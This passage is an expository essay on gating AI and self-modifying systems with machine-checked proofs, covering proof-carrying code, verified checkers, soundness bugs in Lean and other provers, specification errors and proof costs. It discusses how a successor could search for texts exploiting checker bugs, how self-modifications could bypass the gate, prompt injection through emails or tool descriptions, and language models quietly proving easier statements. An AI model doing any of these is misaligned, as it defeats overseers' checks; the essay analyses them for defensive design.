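In the budget example, every payment needs its own proof, because the sentence 40 + 35 ≤ 100 concerns one payment in one known state. A packet filter needs only one proof however many packets it examines, because the sentence to be proved begins "for every state that satisfies the precondition" and so also covers packets that have not arrived yet.

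A general sentence causes no trouble with Löb's theorem here, because the producer supplies one finite proof of the sentence itself, not just a proof that each instance is provable.

Sometimes checking a proof for every action would be too slow, and the only practical choice is a single proof for the whole program. The proof for the TCP filter takes 1.71 milliseconds to check. Packets arrive at 1,000 per second, so if the kernel had to check a proof of that size for each one, it would need 1.71 seconds to check the packets that arrive in one second.

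A proof for a program must cover every case that the precondition allows, so it is usually harder to find than a proof for one action in a known state. The system that runs the program must also keep the precondition true. If the kernel passed a filter a 20-byte packet, the filter's proof would not apply, because it assumes that packets are at least 64 bytes long.

A proposer can make a general sentence easier to prove by building a test into the program. For example, "pay x" is unsafe for some values of x and the total s, but "pay x if s + x ≤ 100, and otherwise do nothing" is safe for all of them, and the proof is very short. The gate checks that proof once, and after that the program only has to compare s + x with 100 before each payment. Necula and Lee recommend adding such tests where a proof is too hard to find. The tests slow the program somewhat, and Necula and Lee's own filters needed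 none.

Real systems have applied this idea to computing resources. Gilmore and Prowse's *Proof-carrying Bytecode* describes a prototype for Java programs in which downloaded code comes with a proof of limits on what it will consume. The receiving computer checks the proof against its owner's policy and runs the program only if it conforms. One proof covers everything the program consumes, so nobody has to approve each use of memory separately.

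An AI agent's plan can fall between a single action and a reusable program. Meijer proposes that the agent write out all its tool calls as a structured plan before it makes any of them. A verifier checks the whole plan before the system executes it. In the email example, the agent writes its plan before it reads any mail, so an instruction hidden in a message can't add a step. If a malicious tool description led the agent to include a step that sends the summary to an outsider, the verifier would find the forbidden data flow and reject the plan.

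Checking the whole plan also catches combinations of tool calls that checking each call alone would miss. But the agent must commit to a plan before it knows what the tools will return, so it has to write any branches into the plan or submit a new one to the gate. Meijer acknowledges that nobody had formally measured how such plans affect an agent's usefulness, and expects some checks to remain at run time.

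### Changes to the system's own code

A self-modification is a program that will replace part of the system, so its proof has to cover what the new code does later, including whether its further changes go through the gate. Suppose the specification requires only that new code keep to the budget. A successor could propose a version that keeps to the budget but can write its next version straight into memory. The gate would accept this version but never check the next one. The invariant for self-modification must therefore require that the budget holds and that every further change still has to pass the gate. Keeping the gate where the successor can't write to it also helps.

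Compilers are a real example of software that helps produce its own next version. A compiler translates programs into a form that a processor can run, and many compilers can translate their own source code. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, a blog post on formal verification, proposes such compilers as a test case for AI safety. Suppose engineers have proved that, for every source program, the compiler's output behaves like the source. The compiler is itself a program, so the theorem applies when it compiles itself. The new compiler behaves like the old one's source code, so it also translates correctly. By induction, the compiler still translates correctly after compiling itself any number of times, even if it gets faster each time.

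Löb's theorem causes no difficulty here, because the compiler doesn't decide anything by proving it. The compiler's correctness theorem describes what the compiler computes, and the engineers can prove it without assuming that some formal system proves only truths. The CakeML compiler has achieved verified self-compilation. CompCert, a better-known verified compiler, can't compile itself because it compiles C but isn't written in C.

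Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes a more general gate for systems that can rewrite the rules they run by. Amin calls the changing system the substrate. A proposer, which can be a person, a language model or a search program, supplies a change and whatever evidence the gate requires. The gate itself is ideally small and mechanical.

Amin's example is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Each interpreter in the tower runs the level below it. A user's program at level 0 can alter the interpreter at level 1, including the rule for applying a function to its arguments. Earlier systems of this kind allowed any such change, which made it very hard to prove anything about the programs they ran. In Amin's version, a change must come with a proof, written in Lean (a language for machine-checked mathematics), that it is a conservative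 extension. Roughly, programs that already worked must keep their results, but the change may give meaning to programs that had none.

The language belongs to the Lisp family, where (+ 1 2) means "apply + to 1 and 2". Likewise, (2 3 4) means "apply 2 to 3 and 4", which ordinarily makes no sense because 2 is not a function. One proposed change makes a number act as multiplication by that number. It passes the gate with its proof, after which (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 and (+ 1 2) is still 3. Another proposed change would double every numerical result, turning (+ 1 2) into 6. No proof can show that this change is a conservative extension, which would have to preserve existing results, so the gate refuses it before it becomes part of the running system.

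Amin distinguishes the policy, which each change must satisfy, from the guarantee, which holds for the system after all the changes so far. Here the policy is that each change be a conservative extension, and the guarantee is that the current system is always a conservative extension of the original. The guarantee follows from the policy because if one change preserves every existing result, and a second preserves every result of the altered system, then the two together preserve the original results. The budget works the same way, with s ≤ 100 as the guarantee.

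The gates in the tower can also change. The gate between levels 0 and 1 follows a policy stored at level 1, and a program can alter that policy only through the gate between levels 1 and 2. That gate follows a policy stored at level 2, and so on. A proposer therefore can't relax the rules for its own changes and get that relaxation approved under the relaxed rules. The program that checks the Lean proofs remains independent of the tower.

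This arrangement still depends on the policies higher up. If the gate between levels 1 and 2 accepts a weaker policy for the gate below it, the lower gate will enforce that policy from then on. In a tower with a highest level, no gate protects the top policy, so the designers have to fix it themselves. Amin's paper is a short invited contribution with small examples, and it leaves open which combinations of substrate and gate can work.

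## What has to be trusted: the checker, the specification and the model of the world

The gate replaces trust in the successor with trust in the trusted base, which is everything whose failure could let a bad action through even though the checker accepted its proof. The register, budget and packet-filter examples show what most of these failures look like.

| Part of the trusted base | What failure looks like |
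|---|---|
| Axioms and inference rules | One axiom is false, so a valid proof has a false conclusion, such as 3 × 5 = 12 |
| The checker's code | The checker accepts a text that is not a proof |
| Compiler, runtime system and hardware | The checker's source code is right, but the running program behaves differently |
| Translation of the action into a sentence | The proof is about writing (2, 6), and the gate writes (3, 5) |
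| Specification | The rule limits each payment to 100 but not the total |
| Assumptions about the environment | The filter's proof assumes packets of at least 64 bytes, and a shorter one arrives |

Most of the evidence about checkers comes from proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), which are programs for writing proofs and checking them by machine. The part that checks the proofs is called the kernel. Users can add axioms, and according to a Rocq forum discussion, *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, the kernel treats a placeholder for an unfinished proof like any other axiom. A gate that uses a proof assistant therefore has to look up which axioms a proof relies on and reject the proof if they include any that the designers did not choose.

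The proposer and any software that helps it search for proofs are outside the trusted base. Excessive strictness in the checker may block a good action, but it can't let a bad one through. Carneiro notes in *Lean4Lean*, for example, that Lean's kernel fails to recognize some expressions that the rules of its logic allow.

### Keeping the checker small

In the 1970s Robin Milner and his colleagues in Edinburgh built a prover called LCF, after the Logic of Computable Functions. They wrote it in ML, a programming language that assigns a type to every piece of data, and gave theorems their own type, called thm. Only the functions in a small kernel can produce a value of this type, and each carries out one inference rule. For example, one function takes the theorems s = t and t = u and returns the theorem s = u. If the middle terms don't match, it returns an error. Code outside the kernel can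 search for a proof by any method, but it can create a theorem only by calling these functions. The design also meant that the computer no longer had to store whole proofs, which had been filling up its memory, according to the preface to the 1979 LCF book, quoted in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (Paulson, 2012).

A prover meets the de Bruijn criterion if it can write out complete proofs that a much simpler program can check. Harrison points out in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* that an LCF prover nearly does this already, since it produces a full proof but doesn't keep each step after the kernel has carried it out. A modified kernel can record the steps for another program to check.

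A separate checker that reads a finished text is the safer choice for a gate, because a successor that can only send a text has fewer ways to interfere. In an LCF prover, the search code runs in the same process as the kernel, and only the programming language stops it from tampering with theorems. Harrison knew of one weakness in this protection, which was that OCaml, the version of ML he used, let programs alter strings after creating them. According to the Rocq discussion, a user can also corrupt the prover's memory, after which no guarantee holds.

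Harrison's prover, HOL Light, has a kernel of about 400 lines. Its logic, higher-order logic (HOL), has ten inference rules, three mathematical axioms and two rules for introducing definitions. Necula and Lee's checker for packet filters was similar in size to HOL Light's kernel.

Even a 400-line kernel can contain subtle mistakes. One kernel routine replaces a type variable, which stands for any type, with a particular type. Consider a function that takes a truth value x and returns a fixed object, also called x, of unspecified type α. The two x's are different variables because their types differ, so the function ignores its input. If α is replaced with the type of truth values and neither variable is renamed, the two become the same variable, and the function returns its input instead. The kernel has to detect this clash and rename one of them. Early versions of HOL provers had bugs of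 this general kind.

### Proving the checker correct

In 2006 Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own kernel. He described the kernel's operations inside the logic, assigned a set to each type, and proved that every inference rule derives only true statements from true statements.

Gödel's second theorem prevents HOL from proving its own consistency, written Con(HOL), unless HOL is inconsistent. Harrison therefore proved two nearby results:

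- HOL proves Con(HOL − ∞), where HOL − ∞ is HOL without its axiom of infinity.
- HOL with an additional axiom, I, proves Con(HOL).

The axiom of infinity states that a certain basic type, the individuals, has infinitely many members. Without the axiom, one individual is enough to interpret the logic. There are two truth values, so there are 2² = 4 functions from truth values to truth values, and 2⁴ = 16 functions from those four to truth values. Every type built this way is finite. Full HOL has an infinite set with room for all of these types, so it can define a complete interpretation of the weaker logic and prove that the weaker logic is consistent.

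The axiom of infinity implies that there are at least as many individuals as natural numbers. Forming functions from a type to truth values then gives ever larger infinities: ℵ₀, 2^ℵ₀, 2^(2^ℵ₀) and so on. HOL can't prove that any single set is large enough to hold them all. Axiom I provides one by asserting that there is a size ι above ℵ₀ such that 2^κ < ι whenever κ < ι. Ordinary set theory proves that such a size exists, so the axiom is not controversial. But a proof in a stronger system won't reassure someone who seriously doubts HOL.

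Harrison was worried about the more practical problem of implementation bugs. Almost all of those found in HOL provers had involved renaming variables, and such bugs produce a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so a correctness proof for the weaker logic covers them. A bug in HOL Light could still have let it accept a false proof of its own correctness, but Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had met elsewhere would show up in exactly this proof. HOL Light could also export the proof to Isabelle/HOL, a prover with a similar logic and a very different internal design.

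His model left out the rules for definitions and simplified how OCaml behaves. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added those rules and produced a working kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a precise mathematical description. They proved that if a kernel function's inputs are legitimate, any theorem it returns is valid.

Kumar and colleagues add no axiom to HOL. They list the properties that a universe of sets must have and prove that the rules are sound, meaning that in any such universe each rule leads from valid statements to valid statements. This result holds even if no such universe exists. Consistency requires at least one universe that satisfies the axioms, which, by Gödel's theorem, HOL cannot prove for itself. They therefore assume that a universe with an infinite set exists, and prove consistency outright only for HOL without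 infinity. Mathematically, this differs little from Harrison's extra axiom, but the assumption appears explicitly in every theorem that depends on it. *HOL in HOL* (2026) makes the same distinction in Isabelle/HOL, where the version with infinity needs a large enough universe of sets as an additional type.

Milawa is a prover that can replace its own checker with a stronger one. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* presents a single theorem covering everything from the meaning of Milawa's logic to the x86 machine code that carries out its checks. The proof is in another prover, HOL4, whose logic is stronger than Milawa's, so Gödel's theorem doesn't rule it out. Anyone who relies on the result has to trust HOL4 and its description of the processor instead of Milawa.

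Rocq's logic treats a proof as a program, and the kernel often has to check whether two expressions compute to the same result. It can always do so only if every such computation ends, a property called normalization. Normalization would imply that Rocq is consistent, so Rocq can't prove its own normalization. The MetaRocq project therefore takes it as an axiom. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) reports that, given this axiom, MetaRocq has a checker proven to accept exactly what the rules allow and to always finish. According to Carneiro, MetaRocq also takes for granted the component that vets recursive definitions, and it can't yet check Rocq's standard library.

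Carneiro's own project, Lean4Lean, began with a full checker for Lean, written in Lean, and left most of the correctness proof for later. It checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and the libraries Mathlib needs in 59 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for the official C++ kernel. The proof covers the main checking functions, but not inductive types (which users define by listing the ways to build their members) or the step that adds new definitions. It also leaves some properties of Lean's rules as conjectures.

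Lean4Lean's proof concerns whether the code follows the rules of Lean's logic, but doesn't show that those rules are consistent. Carneiro had shown earlier that they are, assuming ZFC stays consistent when one adds any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes that ZFC can't prove to exist. That proof doesn't directly cover some features new in Lean 4. Carneiro plans to formalize the argument in Lean with a large-cardinal assumption, which would again mean going beyond the system to prove it consistent.

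### The record of soundness bugs

Most proof checkers have at some time accepted a proof of something false. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2024) puts the rate for Coq at about one critical bug a year. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. Lean 4 added features to the kernel for speed, and some of them introduced bugs.

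| Where | Kind of error | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Early HOL | A definition could mention type variables that the defined constant lacked | Stricter conditions on definitions |
| Early HOL | The code failed to rename clashing variables | Correct renaming |
| Lean 4, found through Lean4Lean | A counter overflowed, and the program continued with the value 0 | The program now stops |
| Lean 4, 22 July 2026 | The kernel missed stray variables in some definitions | An additional check |
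| Lean 4, 28 July 2026 | The kernel did not check some arguments of nested inductive types | The kernel now checks them |
| Nanoda, July 2026 | The checker did not verify a type's name in one kind of expression | Nanoda's developers fixed it |
| Lean 4, September 2026 | A fault in a low-level function for cutting up text, outside the kernel | A patched function |

The late July bug became public when Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of Nanoda, an independent Lean checker written in Rust. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the Lean developers, who trace the two failures to unrelated bugs. The developers proposed a fix within an hour of receiving a short example. They maintain that independent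 checking still works, because the false proof needed a different bug in each program, but they advise people to keep both programs up to date.

This is reassuring about accidental errors, because an error in a proof will seldom pass two checkers that fail on different inputs. A successor that searches for a text both checkers accept, however, needs only one bug in each, as long as a single text can exploit both, and Kumar's example shows that this can happen. A second checker is still worthwhile because a successful attack then requires more bugs, but multiplying the checkers' failure rates would greatly overstate the protection.

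Not all checkers are independent. Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had carried over the kernel's treatment of inductive types. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests Lean checkers, the two programs probably share other bugs. The site runs each checker on valid and invalid proofs, and its maintainers particularly want more invalid ones. Carneiro observes that such testing has limits because soundness bugs tend to be errors the developer never thought of.

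Formal verification can find errors of that kind. Carneiro discovered the overflow in the table when he failed to prove a theorem about the code and worked backward to the reason. The repair prevents the bad result, but his correctness proof still assumes something about that code that is strictly speaking false.

The September bug shows how the compiler can enter the trusted base. A very short false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem got through by way of compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) stresses that the bug was not in the kernel. Lean can run compiled code during a proof and use the answer, which is faster than working through the definitions step by step. Anyone who accepts the result also trusts the compiler and any outside code it calls. Lean4Lean rejects such proofs, and Mathlib avoids them.

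AI models are now helping to find these bugs. Trail of Bits, a security firm, found the September bug while using GPT-5.6 for code review. Patrick Hulin found the 22 July bug with the same model family, according to the Lean (2026) release notes. Exploiting that bug required a hostile program in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect people who used the recommended separate checking procedure. The 28 July bug did affect them. In response, the organization that maintains Lean promised to invest in more testing and more independent checkers.

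### A valid proof of the wrong sentence

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the Collatz case on the blog Machine Logic, that Isabelle and many other provers have had soundness bugs and that another could appear at any time. Yet in a mailing-list exchange with Schmalz and others, he said he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoiled by unrealistic models and incorrect axioms. His experience was with people who wanted correct results, so we can infer little from it about a successor that looks for bugs. It is still good evidence that a perfect checker would not prevent the more common failures.

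A soundness bug can be recognized because it lets someone prove a statement known to be false. A bad specification is harder to spot because it need not produce any contradiction. The limit on single payments in the budget example produced none, and only someone who knew it was meant to cap the total could tell it was wrong.

A recent software project had both kinds of failure. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, and proved in Lean that it was correct. One of the main theorems covers decompressing data that the library itself compressed. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* reports two bugs in the verified software, neither of which contradicted the proofs. One let an attacker make the program unusable, and no specification ruled this out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime system, the C++ code that supports compiled Lean programs. The proofs assume that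 this code is correct.

The specification can also change while someone is translating it into logic. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, describes language models that replace a mathematical problem with an easier one and prove that instead, without showing that the two are equivalent. The gate prevents this for individual actions by writing the sentence itself, but it can't help if designers ask a model to write the specification and the model makes the same substitution there. Reading the result on a screen may not reveal an error either. Participants in the exchange with Schmalz discuss a prover that confuses "False" with "True" when it reads a statement, so the text a person sees differs from the sentence inside the program.

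One commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a 2026 LessWrong post, points out that most programmers work in languages other than the prover's, with large libraries of their own, so somebody also has to translate existing code into the prover before proving anything about it. If the translation leaves out something the real code does, a proof about the translation doesn't cover it.

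### Proofs about the physical world

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that building systems that provably meet human requirements is the only way to be certain that powerful AI will stay under control. They expected AI to make this feasible by finding the proofs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more detailed framework with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the AI meets the specification according to the model.

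Critics doubt that the model of the world can be trusted. Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that for many of the dangers people care about, nobody has an accurate enough model or can measure the starting conditions. For example, there are no equations from which one could derive what a new molecule will do in every human body.

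In logical form, the gate checks a proof of M → S. Here M describes how the world behaves, and S is the claim that the action is acceptable. Suppose a vehicle travels at speed v, can slow down at a rate b, and is a distance d from an obstacle. It can stop in time if

v² / 2b ≤ d.

At 20 metres per second, with b = 8 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 25 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 30 metres away, the gate accepts the proof. On ice, b might be 2, and the vehicle would need 100 metres. The proof is still valid, but M is false, so the proof does not guarantee that the real vehicle will stop in time. A self-contradictory M would be worse, because every action would have a proof.

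The designers can make M more cautious by assuming only that b is at least 2. The proof then holds on ice and on dry roads, but with 30 metres of space the vehicle may go no faster than about 11 metres per second. For this to work, the cases the model allows must include what actually happens, but the model doesn't have to be exact. Engineers can often build such a model for brakes, where they know the main causes of variation and can measure them. It is much harder to build one for the effects of a persuasive message or a new organism, because a model broad enough to be safe would probably rule out almost every action.

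Defenders of formal specifications can fairly reply that every method of judging safety depends on assumptions. Tests depend on future conditions resembling the test conditions, and a human reviewer relies on a mental model that nobody else can inspect. People can criticize a formal model line by line, and a single correction applies to all later proofs. A useful specification also doesn't have to define harm in general. Necula and Lee's policy for packet filters is narrow, and the operating system's kernel controls nearly everything the policy covers. Limits on payments, file access or the speed of a motor are similar.

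These replies support narrow specifications much better than they support a guarantee against every serious harm. They also leave unsolved a problem that grows with the successor's ability. If speed is valuable, a capable proposer will choose the fastest action it can prove acceptable, and that action will be at the limit, where a small error in M matters most.

A monitor can catch some errors in M by comparing M's predictions with sensor readings, and can switch to the fallback when they disagree. The fallback must still be safe at that moment. If the monitor detects the ice only when the vehicle brakes at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from the obstacle, the vehicle can no longer stop in time.

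## What a proof for every step costs

A gate is practical only if the proposer can find proofs, and the checker can verify them, while the proposed actions are still worth taking. Even with a perfect checker and a good specification, the successor will get almost nothing done if each proof takes a month. It helps to separate three burdens, because they fall on different parties.

| Cost | Who bears it | What it depends on |
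|---|---|---|
| Finding a proof | The proposer, including the cost of failed attempts | How hard the sentence is, and how good the search is |
| Writing it out in full | Mostly the proposer, though both sides have to store and transmit it | How small the steps are that the checker accepts |
| Checking it | The gate, and anyone else who wants to confirm the result | The length of the written proof, and how much detail it contains |

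The gate also has to check invalid proofs. An untrusted proposer could keep it busy with enormous ones, so the designers need to limit the size of submissions, even though this will exclude some valid proofs.

### Checking is cheap relative to the length of the proof

According to *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlak, 1998), every formal notion of proof must allow a computer to decide in polynomial time whether a given text proves a given formula. This means that checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If that power is 3, doubling the length makes checking at most about eight times slower.

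The length that matters is usually the proof's, and a proof can be vastly longer than the formula it proves. No computable function of a formula's length gives an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one did, a program could decide whether any first-order formula is provable by checking every text up to that limit, and no program can do this.

Finding a proof by trying every possible text is impractical even when the proof is short, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 texts of 100 symbols. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how much faster a machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols. He thought the time needed might grow only in proportion to n or n². If so, a machine could take over a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions.

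In *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, Buss (2021) points out that such a machine would show that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Buss thinks this unlikely because discovering mathematics seems inherently hard for people and machines alike. There is good reason to believe that finding proofs is much harder than checking them, but logicians have proved only that the time needed must grow at least in proportion to n.

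### Short sentences with enormous proofs

Weaver describes a machine M that can easily prove that a sentence A is provable in T. M may even have a program that provably writes out the proof of A. But the proof is far too long for M to ever finish running the program, so M never gets permission to act on A.

Logicians can construct such sentences. Let T be Peano arithmetic and let Con(n) be the sentence "T has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols". If T is consistent, it can prove Con(n) for any particular n, if necessary by checking every text of at most n symbols. Harvey Friedman and Pudlak showed that these proofs have to be long. Buss reports that Pudlak later improved this result to show that a proof of Con(n) needs at least about n/(log n)² symbols in a suitable formalization.

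The sentence Con(10^100) is short, because 10^100 has only 333 binary digits. But ignoring constant factors, its shortest proof in T has at least about 10^95 symbols, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80).

T can still prove quite briefly that this long proof exists. Feferman's argument is that T either confirms each case by computation or is inconsistent and proves everything. This covers every n at once, so T has a manageable proof of □Con(10^100).

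The checker can't use that proof, because the gate requires a proof of Con(10^100) itself. T does prove the missing step, "if Con(10^100) is provable, then Con(10^100)", and Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this because T also proves Con(10^100). But the conditional can't have a short proof, since combining it with the short proof of □Con(10^100) would give a short proof of Con(10^100). A rule that lets M infer φ after proving □φ would replace those 10^95 or more symbols with a few pages, but M would have to trust T's provability statements.

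Another way to shorten the proof is to add T's consistency to T as an axiom. Con(10^100) then follows in a few lines, because if T has no proof of a contradiction, it has none of at most 10^100 symbols.

Gödel announced a general result of this kind in 1936 but never published a proof. He considered Peano arithmetic, then a system that also deals with sets of numbers, then one that deals with sets of those sets, and so on. Each system proves some theorems of the one before it in far fewer steps, and no computable function limits how many more steps the weaker system needs. In 1952, Andrzej Mostowski proved a version that counts symbols instead of steps, and *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms* (Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, 1971) proved another. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof of Gödel's own claim.

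Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem shows that adding a single axiom can make some proofs much shorter. If a system T is undecidable when the negation of a sentence α is added as an axiom, then no computable function bounds the size of a theorem's shortest proof in T given the size of its shortest proof in T + α. *A Note on the Decidability of the Necessity of Axioms* (2014) uses the fact that any consistent system containing a modest part of arithmetic is undecidable, provided that a program can list its axioms. If T is such a system and can't prove α, then T + ¬α is also such a system, so the theorem applies.

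The theorem has a short proof by contradiction. Suppose there were such an f.

1. Take any sentence ψ. In T + α, the sentence "α or ψ" has a short proof, because α is an axiom. The length of this proof depends only on the lengths of α and ψ.
2. If T also proves "α or ψ", then f gives a limit on the length of its shortest proof in T.
3. A program can check every text up to that limit, so it can decide whether T proves "α or ψ".
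4. T proves "α or ψ" exactly when T + ¬α proves ψ. The program therefore decides what T + ¬α proves, which contradicts the assumption that T + ¬α is undecidable.

This matters when the successor reasons in a stronger system than the checker does. Even if the checker's system can prove the required sentence, the successor's proof may become too long to write when translated into that system. Adding α to the checker would help, but α would then be part of the trusted base.

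Known lower bounds on proof length don't show that proofs about ordinary actions are usually enormous. Pudlak notes that for strong systems, logicians have proved such bounds only for artificial statements. Nobody has shown, for instance, that the four-color theorem has no short proof in set theory. The proof that a payment of 35 keeps the total at or below 100 is short.

A more ordinary cause of long proofs is a format that doesn't allow lemmas to be reused. Suppose a proof has 30 lemmas and uses each one twice to prove the next. If every use needs a fresh derivation, the proof will contain the first lemma more than 500 million times. A checker that stores each lemma avoids this but needs more memory. Pudlak compares the memory to a blackboard, on which a lecturer has to keep every lemma until its last use.

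### A proof of 200 terabytes

*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) settled whether one can divide the positive whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². One can do this for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

To prove that a division exists for 7,824, it is enough to produce one, which a computer can check in a second. Proving that none exists for 7,825 requires ruling out every possible division, and that proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Safety claims often resemble the second result, because they are claims that no permitted case goes wrong.

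Heule and colleagues used SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true or show that there is none. They split the problem into a million cases and solved them on 800 processor cores in about two days.

| Task | Approximate processor-hours |
|---|---|
| Splitting the problem and solving the cases | 35,000 |
| Solving it with the original search settings (estimate) | 300,000 |
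| Checking the proof | 16,000 |

Better search settings cut the time needed to find the proof by almost a factor of ten, and checking it then took nearly half as long as finding it. For Necula and Lee's packet filters, checking a proof was thousands of times faster than finding it. The difference arises because a SAT solver's proof is largely a record of its search, and the checker has to repeat much of that work. For proofs like this, a better search won't necessarily reduce the time the gate spends checking.

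Compression reduced the proof to 14 terabytes, which was still too large to share conveniently, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate that describes how to split the problem. Anyone can regenerate the proof from the certificate in about 13,000 processor-hours and then check it. This saves storage and transmission but makes the recipient do much of the prover's work. The recipient doesn't have to trust the solver, because the checker still examines every step the solver produces.

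### How much detail to write down

The proposer can make checking faster by writing down more. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, designed a proof format for SAT solvers on this principle. Their running example starts with five assumptions about three statements p, q and r:

1. p or q
2. not p, or q
3. p, or not q
4. not p, or r
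5. not q, or not r

These assumptions contradict each other. A typical solver's proof lists only the new conclusions, while the more detailed format also gives the reasons in the right order.

| Line | Bare proof | Detailed proof |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | p | p, from 1 and 3 |
| 7 | q | q, from 6 and 2 |
| 8 | r | r, from 6 and 4 |
| 9 | contradiction | contradiction, from 7, 8 and 5 |

The detailed proof cites the lines that justify each conclusion, so the checker can look them up instead of searching for them, as it must with the bare proof. The detailed format also marks lines that the checker can discard, such as lines 1 and 3 once it has reached line 6. On the larger test problems, this discarding alone made checking more than ten times faster.

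On 280 problems from SAT competitions, a checker written in C verified the detailed proofs in 14 minutes, while a standard checker working from the bare proofs needed more than 30 hours. The 14 minutes don't include adding the detail, which took Cruz-Filipe and colleagues more than three days with a modified version of the standard checker. The extra work is still worthwhile for a gate, because the proposer can do it on its own machines with software that nobody has to trust.

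Cruz-Filipe and colleagues also built a checker that they had proved correct in Coq, and used it on the Pythagorean triples proof.

| Stage | Processor-days |
|---|---|
| Regenerating the proof (175 terabytes) | 508 |
| Adding the missing detail (389 terabytes) | 871 |
| Checking with the verified checker | 2,608 |

Checking the proof took about seven years of processor time, five times as long as regenerating it. The million cases are independent, so many machines can share the work. The checker never needed more than 67 megabytes of memory.

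Part of this overhead came from using a verified checker. It ran out of time on 20 of the 280 competition problems. On the other 260, checking took 2.8 times as long as with the standard checker, counting the time to add detail. When Cruz-Filipe and colleagues replaced the checker's verified code for handling sets with the set library of OCaml, the language the checker ran in, it finished all 280 and took only 75 percent longer than the standard checker. But anyone relying on that version also has to trust that the library is correct.

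Provers for richer logics often leave larger gaps in their proofs. Taprogge, Sariyanto and Steen, in *A light-weight proof checker for TSTP refutations*, describe a 2026 checker that fills the gaps by having other automated provers prove each step again. This can fail even when the step is correct, because the new search may run out of time. A gate that used this method could therefore refuse a good action, and its trusted base would also have to include the other provers. Fully detailed proofs avoid both problems, but Taprogge and colleagues note that such proofs take substantial effort to implement and slow down proof production.

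Researchers have long disagreed about how serious this overhead is. In the early 1990s, several critics of LCF-style provers argued that breaking every proof into elementary steps would be too slow for large applications. Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, looked for theory or case studies to support this claim and found none. In his experience, people using HOL spent most of their time thinking. That was a good answer when people had to find the proofs, but if AI systems find them much faster, writing out and checking the steps will take up a larger share of the total time.

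### Proofs by people and proofs by AI

The best-known measure of the human effort involved comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. In 2009, its developers finished proving that the code behaves as its specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years, of which roughly nine went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Few organizations would do that much work to approve a program they expect to replace soon.

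AI has made some proofs cheap to find. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing open problems. The computation needed to find these results cost roughly $2,000 in total, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the ten Lean proofs contain no placeholders for unfinished steps.

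The $2,000 covers only finding the solutions, not preparing the manuscripts or writing the Lean proofs. We also can't tell from it how often the model fails. Willison (2026), who read the figure as a price per problem, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

A much larger release followed on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results came from a fixed procedure averaging about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation each. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all of them came from a single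 agent answering a single prompt. By contrast, OpenAI's September work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, used a large group of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars. The cost of finding a proof evidently varies greatly from one problem to another.

Many of the 722 manuscripts have no formal proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean formalization. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged earlier that year that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review. A gate can't use a manuscript that needs expert review, even if its argument is good.

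The model's success rate may be higher or lower than the 9 percent we get by dividing 372 by 4,000. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the manuscripts as those that OpenAI considered significant enough to publish, so the model may have solved other problems too. Some of the published proofs may be wrong.
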